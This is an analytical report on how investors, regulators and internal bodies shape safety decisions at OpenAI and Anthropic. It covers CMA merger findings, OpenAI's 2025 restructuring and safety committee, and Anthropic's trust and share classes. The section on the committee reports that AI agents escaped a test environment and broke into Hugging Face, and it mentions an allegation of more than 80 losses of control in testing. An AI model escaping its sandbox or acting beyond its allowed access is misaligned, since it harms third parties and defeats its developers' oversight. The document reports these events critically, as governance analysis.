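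When the CMA assesses whether an investor has material influence over a company, it considers supply contracts and financial dependence as well as votes and board seats. A lender may have such influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a particular policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company is less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the investor. This would cover a board that drops a planned release delay because it expects the investor to object, even if no one has yet.

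Both tests concern what an investor is able to do, so a finding of material influence is good evidence that the investor can apply pressure, but not that it has done so.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Material influence? | De facto control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Not at the time of the decision |

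In none of these cases did the CMA go on to a full merger investigation, but its reasons were quite different.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

By 2024 Amazon had put $4 billion into notes that could convert into non-voting shares in Anthropic. It could raise concerns about significant business issues with Anthropic's management and advise on them. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepted that such rights could contribute to material influence, but did not decide whether they had. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25% in the UK. The CMA therefore could not review the deal, whatever influence Amazon had.

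The CMA found in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google had non-voting shares, no right to a board seat and no material influence. A side letter, a separate agreement that adds to the main contract, gave Google consultation rights similar to Amazon's. The letter dated from October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Without that inquiry, outsiders might have thought Google was a shareholder with no special access to management.

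Several facts counted against a finding that Google had material influence over Anthropic. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might conflict with Google's. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud supplier, and Anthropic could sell its models and raise money without Google. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the two companies, but most of it was technical, and the CMA saw no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. The supply and funding agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for its commercial decisions.

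This is fairly strong evidence about most business decisions, but a safety delay may be different. Amazon and Google disagree about which cloud Anthropic should favour, but both would lose cloud revenue if a model were delayed. In the earlier example, a board would give up a delay worth 6 if its only supplier could impose a loss of 8. If two suppliers each provide half of the computing power and could each impose a loss of 4, the board can resist either one but not both together. But they would struggle to act together, because each would gain Anthropic's business if the other cut it off. Having two suppliers therefore protects Anthropic even when both oppose a delay, as long as they compete.

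The CMA had also found that Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral did not give it material influence over the company. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) notes that Microsoft's stake was below 1% and carried no special voting rights. The law firm adds that a joint research agreement can also create influence if it restricts a company's commercial independence.

### Microsoft at OpenAI

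The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 because it suspected that Altman's return had given Microsoft more control. Microsoft eventually acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The time limit for reviewing that change had passed, so the CMA only had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since become de facto control.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. Microsoft thus gave up its strongest formal right over the board in the same year it made its largest investment. The published text gives no reason for the change.

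Microsoft's remaining votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. Its influence came mainly from money, computing power and intellectual property. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, and that it could put OpenAI under significant pressure through its control of computing power. Most of the supporting examples are blacked out.

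One right that remains concerns access to OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company used OpenAI's publicly sold service to build its product instead. The visible text doesn't establish that Microsoft refused consent. If it did, the same right could stop a developer from sharing a model with outside testers, for example, but this would depend on wording that the CMA removed. Microsoft seems to have been content, however, for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

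In December 2023, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but in September 2024 it described several ways in which Microsoft could put pressure on it, with examples. OpenAI had reason to understate Microsoft's influence in 2023, when it may have hoped to avoid an investigation, and to overstate it by 2024, when it was seeking better terms from Microsoft. The CMA's finding carries more weight than either submission because it also rests on internal documents from both companies.

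The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the crisis of November 2023. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board after Altman's removal. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part. It also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors was "not decisive". This supports the view that Microsoft and the staff were effective only together. The published decision gives less information about how the old directors weighed the threats from Microsoft and the staff, because the only evidence it cites from those directors is an article by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

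The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not have de facto control of OpenAI, because OpenAI could act against Microsoft's interests and had become less dependent on it. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, and its board had grown from four members to ten. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply computing power. The CMA relied particularly on such recent changes, so its decision doesn't settle whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, after about fifteen months of preliminary work.

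OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept their largest investors off their boards, yet the CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI and that Google had none over Anthropic. The main difference was that OpenAI depended more on Microsoft than Anthropic did on Google. This supports the argument that a developer's alternatives to an investor matter more than the investor's votes, although the comparison would be stronger if the CMA had also reached a conclusion on the influence of Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier.

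### Why silence on safety settles nothing

Neither authority published an example of an investor trying to change a safety decision, but both were investigating competition. The CMA, for example, wanted to know whether Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies. An email from an investor urging OpenAI to shorten a safety test would have been relevant to influence over its product launches, but officials might not have searched for it, and could have redacted it if they had found it.

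The CMA's decision on OpenAI records one statement about safety, OpenAI's claim that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. The CMA did not test this claim separately. Even if OpenAI set its safety budget freely, it may well have considered how Microsoft would react to a late release.

### Later changes to the rules

The CMA has since revised its guidance on when it will examine an investment. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the new version took effect on 28 October 2025 and clarified the test for material influence. Another firm, Clifford Chance, had complained that the draft allowed stakes below 15% to count in some circumstances without specifying which. That flexibility could help the CMA examine a cloud company with a small stake and a large supply contract, but it makes the outcome harder for developers to predict.

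Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom* (2026) explains that companies still don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, except for larger deals by firms that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" in digital markets. In the US, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) said it was uncertain how much the FTC study would matter under the Trump administration. A developer's board can't count on either regulator to discover a side letter, let alone consider its implications for safety.

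## OpenAI's restructuring: funding made conditional on new investor rights

OpenAI's nonprofit board kept its formal powers over the company's business after reversing its firing of Sam Altman in November 2023. The next challenge to those powers came in 2024 and 2025, when investors promised OpenAI $46.6 billion, more than half of which it stood to lose if it did not change its structure in time.

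### Money with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion from investors including Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The investors expected OpenAI to become a more conventional for-profit company and lift the cap on their returns. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. It planned to have other investors provide $10 billion of this.

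| Money | Deadline for restructuring | If OpenAI missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion, paid in October 2024 | October 2026 | Investors could ask for their money back, or it would become debt (press accounts differ) |
| $10 billion, due in April 2025 | None | Not affected |
| $30 billion, due by the end of 2025 | 31 December 2025 | The instalment could shrink to $10 billion |

This was staged financing, but the investors took the unusual step of tying the money to a change in their own rights instead of a product or sales figure. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, so losing up to $26.6 billion would have hurt it badly.

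OpenAI explained the change in its first plan, published in December 2024, by saying that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Conventional equity has no profit cap, and that alone can change how an investor views a safety delay. Suppose a stake will be worth $50 billion if OpenAI succeeds and nothing otherwise, and a delay lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. If the investor's return is capped at $10 billion, the delay has an expected cost of $200 million. Without the cap, the expected cost is $1 billion, which gives the investor five times as much financial reason to object, even though it has no more votes.

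### Why OpenAI dropped its first plan

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

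The nonprofit could not agree to this on its own, because state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most deals between an AI developer and its investors have no such representative. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, within days of the funding round, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank.

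In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with the two offices in its announcement. This is better evidence of a changed decision than exists in almost any case involving an investor, because the original plan is on record, the outcome was different, and both sides agree on at least part of the cause.

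OpenAI faced other pressures to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argued that giving up control would breach the nonprofit's duty to its beneficiaries. Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion and had offered to buy the nonprofit's assets. Not For Private Gain's later statement cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a hostile takeover. A friendly nonprofit that controls the board can protect managers from shareholders, as well as protect the public from both, so OpenAI's executives may not have minded the concession much.

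The attorneys general then obtained a further concession from OpenAI. The revised plan of May 2025 left the PBC's directors with an ordinary duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI would no longer have to put the mission first. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that a separate group of critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By October, however, it had accepted a rule that directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

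The investors' deadline was meant to hurry OpenAI into giving them better terms, but it probably also gave more leverage to the officials and everyone else whose consent OpenAI needed. Each month the officials took brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion, and they lost little by waiting.

The investors also accepted nonprofit control, and SoftBank paid its remaining share in December 2025. It may have mainly wanted better cash-flow rights, which it got. Or its threat to withhold money may have lost force by then, because the recapitalisation valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. At that valuation, the $20 billion that SoftBank and its partners could have withheld would buy shares worth roughly $33 billion, so refusing to pay would have meant giving up a gain of about $13 billion.

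### What Microsoft received for its consent

OpenAI also needed Microsoft to agree. The clause requiring this isn't public, but Microsoft's existing rights suggest why OpenAI could not go ahead alone. Microsoft had a capped claim on the old company's profits, a share of its revenue and a licence to its technology. Restructuring meant deciding how many shares in the new company that claim was worth and whether the licence would carry over. The CMA had found that Microsoft's few remaining votes covered the usual protections for a financial investor, which often include a veto over changes to the investor's own class of shares.

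The negotiations were tense. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which would have put pressure on Microsoft in turn. The companies announced an outline agreement in September and the final terms on 28 October, the day the attorneys general cleared the restructuring.

Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in the PBC, worth about $135 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). It also kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply further computing power.

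This last change makes it easier for OpenAI to turn to another supplier, but the purchase commitment makes delays riskier. If OpenAI spread the $250 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $480 million a week whether or not it had a new model to sell. A safety board could still halt a release, but the company would need plenty of cash or revenue from older models to cover its payments during a long halt.

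Microsoft obtained a change to a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that had given the nonprofit one of its more unusual powers. No public evidence shows that Microsoft used its consent to demand a change in how OpenAI tests or releases models.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's old licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore, in principle, have withheld the company's most powerful technology from its largest investor, or decided not to sell it at all. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

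A clause of this kind resembles the contracts in Aghion and Bolton's theory, where control shifts when a certain signal appears. Its weakness was that the signal was a matter of opinion, and OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early. Microsoft would then have had a strong reason to dispute the declaration in court. The financial test was easier to check, but profits are a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

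The October 2025 agreement required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. It also made such a declaration matter much less, because Microsoft's licence would now cover models built after AGI, subject to safety measures that the companies did not specify. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would end. Microsoft would also lose its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

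In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technical progress. Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. The arrival of AGI, which would once have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's new technology, would now have little effect on the commercial relationship, except perhaps on access to research methods.

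Not For Private Gain calls the loss of nonprofit control over AGI "poignant", but accepts that such control would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing. The practical loss is hard to judge, because a board that declared AGI to restrain Microsoft would have faced a lawsuit and an angry supplier, and might never have dared. But the board's power to declare AGI was a rare right that let it threaten an investor, and OpenAI's need for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring gave Microsoft a chance to negotiate the removal of that right.

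### Who got what

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for ordinary shares and a warrant (a right to receive more shares later). The table entries are for October 2025.

| Holder | Cash-flow rights | Control rights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years | Appoints all PBC directors and can remove them; can veto a sale or a change of mission; can halt releases |
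| Microsoft | About 27%, a share of revenue, and a large cloud contract | Votes as a shareholder; appoints no directors |
| Other investors and employees | About 47% together, with no cap | Vote as shareholders |

It is hard to tell whether the Foundation got a fair price, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the old profit caps nor the number of shares the warrant covers. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Later investors had diluted the stake to less than a quarter of OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion.

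The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors while it holds those shares. The PBC also needs the Foundation's consent to sell itself, dispose of major assets, change its mission or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes on directors. Other investors cannot outvote the Foundation on these matters, however much they invest.

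Investors did gain one new control right over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's charter lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal for it to pass. Microsoft could then block it by also voting against it, since the remaining shareholders have only 47%.

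The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director for putting safety first but could not pick the successor. The prospect of removal may still make a director hesitate to put safety first, and a successor who has seen it happen may hesitate too.

OpenAI's chief executive has become harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that removal now requires two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The claim comes from David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, but it concerns the text of a document that OpenAI could easily have produced to contradict him. There seem to have been eight such directors in late 2026, in which case six would have to agree to a removal and any three could block it.

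### The power to halt a release

The Foundation's most direct power over safety belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). By September, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair.

The committee can require safety measures for a model, including a halt to its release, even if the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because those thresholds cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Economists call this kind of power a residual control right, here over safety. The agreement with California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

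Two further rules support it. Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives all the information its directors receive. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

Directors who obeyed this rule would choose the delay in the earlier example, which costs investors $80 million and spares the public $100 million of expected harm. They would also wait if the expected harm were only $20 million, so the rule requires more caution than weighing everyone's losses equally would. But the directors' duty is to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a director who sincerely believes that people benefit from getting new models quickly could release one early without breaking the rule.

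Whether the power exists in practice has been disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman counts against this claim, although the board had to reverse it. Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay "two times". He said that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

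This sworn testimony shows that the committee has changed the timing of releases, but not how it would fare against determined opposition. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened, and a delay of a few days costs investors very little. Some of the delays may also date from before the restructuring, when investors had different rights.

The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, or the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore don't know how OpenAI distinguishes a safety decision from a commercial one. A decision to sell a model to the military, or to cut a test from six weeks to two because a competitor is about to launch, could be described as either.

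The committee's oversight also does not clearly extend to Microsoft. It covers the nonprofit and the companies the nonprofit controls, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee halted a finished model, Microsoft might already have a copy and a licence to use it, which is a practical concern given the GPT-4 test in India.

### A test the committee did not visibly pass

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its unreleased models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. On 27 June, before the attack, OpenAI staff had traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

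Letting that test continue was a safety decision, and probably a more consequential one than many release decisions. No public information shows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A power to halt releases does little about dangers that arise during testing, and a committee can oversee more than releases only if employees tell it what they have seen. The people running the tests had the real authority, as Aghion and Tirole would predict.

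Nothing suggests that an investor asked for the test to continue. Investors' hopes of rapid growth, competition with other labs, or the researchers' own enthusiasm may have encouraged OpenAI to hurry, but the public record doesn't show which of these did.

The committee may also have too few people. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, though it had hired several people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was "not a research organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The safety researchers do work at the PBC, but the terms the attorneys general negotiated give the Foundation the final say on safety.

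### The same people on two boards

The Foundation supervises the PBC, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director not on the PBC's board. The agreements required at least one more such director within a year. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been working for the US government. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of OpenAI, counts two such directors out of eleven.

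The OpenAI Foundation also put Christiano on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He brings the technical knowledge that Weiss suspected independent outsiders would often lack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

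The other nine directors sit on both boards and have different duties on each. They might vote as PBC directors to sign a cloud contract that makes delays expensive, then have to decide as Foundation directors whether the PBC is moving too fast. California required annual training on how to keep the two roles apart. Training can help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but it doesn't help one who would have to overrule a decision they had already supported.

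Overlap between the two boards has some benefit for oversight. Foundation directors with no connection to the business would know less about it, and ignorance had already weakened the 2023 board. The arrangement for Kolter and Christiano, who sit on the Foundation's board and have a right to observe the PBC's, seems a better compromise because they get the information without sharing responsibility for the company's profits.

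A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI appointed the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Both banks are significant customers of OpenAI. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit also drew attention to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Vélez and Vince are independent of management, but it would be hard to call some of the directors financially independent.

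The Foundation itself is no longer financially disinterested. A delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value in October 2025 would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant, which pays out only after a tenfold rise, could bias the safety committee towards speed. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a plain reading the mission-only rule requires directors to ignore its financial interest too. They may find that difficult when they believe the money would do good.

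### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

California's agreement is a contract, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it without the other's consent. Investors and members of the public are not parties to it. Delaware's terms are conditions on its promise not to object. Both attorneys general can also use their general powers over charities, for instance if the Foundation's directors let a dangerous release go ahead for the sake of profit.

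The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a sale of the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But he has no veto, so he would have to persuade a judge to stop the transaction. OpenAI's senior managers must also meet his staff every quarter.

Bonta had aims besides safety. The agreement's first provision keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among his achievements. An elected official who wants jobs to stay in the state may hesitate to press a large employer hard. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) urged him, on behalf of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic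 organisations, to reopen the agreement.

Six months later, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, and does not list breach of the 2025 agreement as a cause of action. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

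Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give his office the details, even after subpoenas. No court has tested this allegation yet. If it is true, Bonta was in much the same position as the 2023 board, because a year of regular access to OpenAI's managers had not given him the information he wanted.

### After the trial, and before a listing

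Musk's lawsuit asked the court to remove Altman and reverse the restructuring. The court dismissed the case in May 2026 without ruling on whether the restructuring was proper, so it remains in place.

The verdict cleared one obstacle to selling shares to the public. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the US financial regulator. The company had not settled on a date and thought some of its plans would be "easier as a private company". Dina mentions 2027 as a possibility. OpenAI does not appear to have published any version of the filing, so investors and the public can't yet check whether the Foundation's shares and the safety committee's contract will carry over unchanged.

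By then investors had attached new conditions to their money. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of it would arrive only after OpenAI met conditions that, according to press reports, could include a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI. A listing condition gives OpenAI a reason to avoid anything that might unsettle buyers of its shares, such as a long and unexplained halt to its main product, even though it doesn't directly restrict safety decisions.

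A future investor could go further and offer money on condition that the Foundation give up its Class N shares, and with them its right to appoint the PBC's directors, much as the 2024 investors did with the profit cap. The Foundation's board is free to agree. Nine of the eleven people voting on the offer would also be responsible for the company that needed the money, and Bonta would have three weeks to go to court.

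## Anthropic's share classes and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent like the one OpenAI relied on to keep investors from choosing its directors. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members", and gave the trust a special class of shares that lets it elect part of the board. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, most of the shareholders' ordinary votes went to a company owned by seven founders. The power to overrule the trust seems to have passed to the founders and employees.

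### The 2023 design

The trust's Class T shares would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic also had to give the trustees advance notice of certain important actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot block such a transfer themselves, but early notice gives them time to ask the directors they elected to vote against it.

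Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no vote on who they are. Because the trust is a purpose trust, it has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties. The trust agreement therefore allowed the company, and groups of shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce its terms in court. Investors can use this right to make the trustees follow the trust's purpose, but not to change that purpose.

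The supermajority override was a stronger power. It let a large enough share of stockholders change the trust and its powers even if every trustee objected, and Anthropic planned to raise the required share as the trust gained seats. Some safeguard is sensible, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise entrench bad judgement, but investors could also use the override against trustees who were doing their job well. Investors did take an interest in Anthropic's governance. After OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, they were "frantically" questioning Brian Israel, one of Anthropic's lawyers, according to TIME.

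Anthropic did not announce the thresholds, but they later became known through its charter. Longterm Wiki's entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes two routes that applied before November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares. The other required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy.

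### Could Amazon and Google have ended the trust?

Neither Amazon's nor Google's stake in Anthropic would have counted towards the 75% threshold for ending the trust. The UK competition authority found in 2024 that Google's shares carried no votes and that Amazon's notes would convert into non-voting shares. Critics worried that the two companies owned enough of Anthropic to help end the trust. Some also imagined an activist investor buying enough shares to reach the threshold, installing managers who cared more about profit and then selling at a higher price.

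Excluding those shares also made it easier for the other shareholders to pass an override. Amazon and Google now own 28% of Anthropic between them. If they had owned that much under the old rule, and it had counted every share, they could have blocked an override but would have needed another 47% to pass one. With their shares excluded, owners of 54% of the company, three-quarters of the remaining 72%, could have passed one. The rule protected the trust from Anthropic's largest suppliers by giving more weight to founders, employees and venture investors.

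The charter no longer contains the override. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported Fried and Reiter's view that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September contained no such provision, according to loops. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any remaining way to overrule the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that point.

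### Empty seats

The trust was slow to use its power over the board. Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, an early profile of the company's leaders, describes it as controlling some of the seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director. But Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, ending the trust's majority after little more than a month, and his seat was still empty in early October.

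The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The shareholders' directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would have decided.

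An investor could have benefited from this without threatening anyone. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. Such conflicts may also help explain the delay in replacing him, because many people who understand the AI business well enough to oversee Anthropic also have money or a job that depends on one of its competitors or customers.

Turnover among the trustees has been high too. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust, but he was no longer a member by October. The trust then had four trustees and one vacancy:

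- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic presented as part of the effort to hold the company to its mission
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose arrival Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October

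None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair description of its present members, although the original trustees included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The current trustees are probably well qualified to judge whether a director is honest and competent, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model is safe to release.

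### The investors' director

Razavi's seat once carried more power than a single vote. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. Even with a majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%), the trust's directors could not approve these matters alone. They needed one more vote, from the investors' director or a founder.

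Anthropic kept the list of matters secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included any related to safety. The rule could prevent the board from acting but could not force it to release a model. It might still have had an effect during a long delay in releasing one if, say, Anthropic had needed the approval for an unusual share sale to pay its bills.

By September 2026, only a small part of this power remained in the charter. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of new shares without the approval of the investors' director, existing investors would receive some compensation for dilution. loops thinks a separate investors' rights agreement probably gave the director further powers. Preferred shareholders lost their own board seat when the company listed.

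### Five classes of shares

The founders had no extra votes before the listing. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to create a special class of shares for them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic published the full plan on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. The plan divides the company's common stock into five classes.

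| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
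| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Extra votes for founders have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders hold a majority of the votes but have no right to elect a majority of the board.

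The "general vote" covers matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Class N shares carry no vote on these matters. Delaware law gives even non-voting shareholders a vote on some changes, such as a charter amendment that would make their own class worse off, which lets them protect their shares but not direct the company.

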